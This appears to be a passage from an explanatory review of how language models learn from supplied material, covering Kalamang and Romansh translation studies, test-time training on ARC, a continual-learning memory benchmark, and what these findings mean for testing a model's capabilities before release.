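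For MTOB, SIEVE started from about 50,000 tokens of the Kalamang material and skipped the relevance check. Qwen3 8B scored 15.88 chrF into English with no material, 19.10 with a cartridge and 24.48 after SIEVE, with 16,000 generated training items for each method. The paper is inconsistent about how this compares with prompting. SIEVE matches the prompt according to one passage, but both methods fall short of it according to another. SIEVE's lead over cartridges is also uncertain, because cartridges scored up to 33.5 with a different model in their developers' tests.

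### Training on one puzzle at a time

Both methods train on a text once and then answer many questions about it. *Test-time training* instead trains on each problem as it arrives. Akyürek and others applied it to ARC in 2024. For a puzzle with three solved examples, the method hides the output of one, puts the other two in the context and trains the model to produce the hidden output. It repeats this with each of the other examples and with altered copies, such as rotated grids. The model then attempts the real question with all three examples in its context.

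Test-time training combines learning from context with training, and each set of weight changes is used for only one puzzle. The best ARC competition entry of 2024 also trained during the test, but reasoning models have since done far better without changing their weights.

### Learning a language or learning to use a dictionary

Training can also teach a model to make better use of the material it is given. Šnajdr and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on translation for four varieties of Romansh (a language of Switzerland) and seven other languages. The prompts included dictionary entries, sentence pairs and any available grammar passages. The team compared *supervised fine-tuning*, which makes each token of a reference translation more probable, with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several translations and training makes the better ones more probable.

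The reinforcement-learning method gives each translation an *advantage*,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its chrF score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. If four translations score 20, 30, 40 and 50, the mean is 35 and the standard deviation is 11.2. The best one gets an advantage of +1.34 and the worst gets −1.34. The model never sees the reference translation.

The team then tested the models on Romansh and on five languages absent from this training: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. These are average chrF scores, with the averages for the unseen languages calculated from the published figures and all scores converted from the paper's scale of 0 to 1:

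| Training | Romansh, no material | Romansh, with material | Unseen languages, no material | Unseen languages, with material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 34.1 | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Supervised | 46.4 | 60.2 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 26.8 |

Supervised training produced better results than reinforcement learning on Romansh but much worse results on the unseen languages. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, with an average score on the unseen languages of 14 before training, 9 after supervised training and 24 after reinforcement learning.

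Šnajdr and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each kind of training rewards. Supervised training provides the right word at every position, so a model can reduce its errors by memorising Romansh vocabulary, whether or not it uses the dictionary. The supervised model still scored 46.4 without any material, which shows that it had memorised a lot of Romansh, but that knowledge is useless for Wolof. Reinforcement learning gives only one score per sentence, so it is a poor way to memorise words. Using the dictionary and example sentences raises that score in any language, so the skill carries over to new ones.

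This explains why supervised training helped less with new languages, but not why the material made the supervised model's translations worse. Its score on Kachin was only 1.3, so something more basic may have gone wrong, such as writing in the wrong language. The prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the reference translations don't contain, so supervised training may have taught the model to skip the reasoning. The exception was Kalamang, where the supervised model scored 28.6 with the material, compared with 25.6 for the untrained one.

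The team also repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the material left out of both training and testing. For translation into Kalamang, removing the dictionary lowered the score by 8.4 points and removing the sentence pairs lowered it by 7.3. Removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models benefit little from a grammar's prose.

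For translating into Kalamang, having the material during the test mattered more than having it during training. A model trained without the material but given it for the test scored about 28, compared with 17 for a model that had it only during training and about 35 for one that had it both times.

### Keeping past attempts

A model can also learn from its own experience, for example by working with the same database for a week. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test this with sequences of related tasks in six domains. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the public leaderboard, lists 301 tasks in total:

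- 19 software issues in one shared code base
- 90 radio scans of the same band
- 20 clinical studies, used to estimate patients' survival
- 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits
- 12 forecasts of furniture sales

Each sequence has a hidden structure that the system can discover. In the database, for instance, column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

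The benchmark measures the gain by rerunning the same system with its memory wiped before every task. Suppose a system needs 3 queries with its memory and 12 without it. Its rewards are 12/15 = 0.8 and 3/15 = 0.2, so the gain is 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, the normalised gain is 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of remembering. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes and revises them as it goes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a written playbook after each task. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one conversation and condense it when it gets long. These are the average normalised gains, in per cent:

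| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

The results suggest that no memory system clearly improved on keeping all past attempts in the context. The paper goes further and concludes that keeping them beats dedicated memory systems. That is true of the best result, but Mem0 tied with the whole history on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures on Snorkel AI's leaderboard differ a little from the paper's and put Mem0 ahead on GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%. Some memory systems also cost much more. A full run with ACE cost $62.80, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its whole history.

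Keeping the whole history in context also has limits. The sequences are short enough for a large context window to hold much of the history, but a system that worked for months would eventually have to discard or condense some of it. Systems often repeated early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. With its whole history in context, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first task after the environment changed, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

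The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and none learned much from the clinical studies. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that change the weights, so their results can't show whether training on past attempts would preserve lessons better than keeping them in the context.

### Testing a model before release

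A test without teaching material measures what a model can do from its weights alone, so it can favor the wrong model for users who supply material. When translating unseen languages without material, the model that Šnajdr and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored 11.9, slightly below the untrained model's 13.4. When both models were given material, the trained model scored 26.8 and the untrained model 18.3.

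A model that scores low on a test without the relevant material may still score well with that material in its prompt. Suppose a developer removes every text about a dangerous procedure from the training data, and the model then fails every question about it. This is evidence that the model doesn't know the procedure, but a user who has a manual can put it in the prompt. To find out whether the model could then help, the developer has to run the test with the manual in the prompt.

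A model's performance also depends on how the tester presents the material. Gemini wrote much better Kalamang with a few relevant pairs in its prompt than with all of them, so one badly arranged prompt could make a model look much less capable than it is. Access to tools can make an even larger difference, as it did when GPT-5.4 wrote programs in Brainfuck. Testers should therefore use the best material a user could plausibly get, try several arrangements of it, and give the model the tools that users will have.

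Even then, the result is only a lower bound, because some users will find better material or write better prompts. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune the model, and NLLB learned some Kalamang after only an hour of fine-tuning.

Some models can't do a task even with the material in the prompt, as Llama 3.1 8B's results with the discount rules show. Some material is also hard to get. For a user who can't find the manual, the score without material is more relevant, because it measures how much the model can supply by itself.
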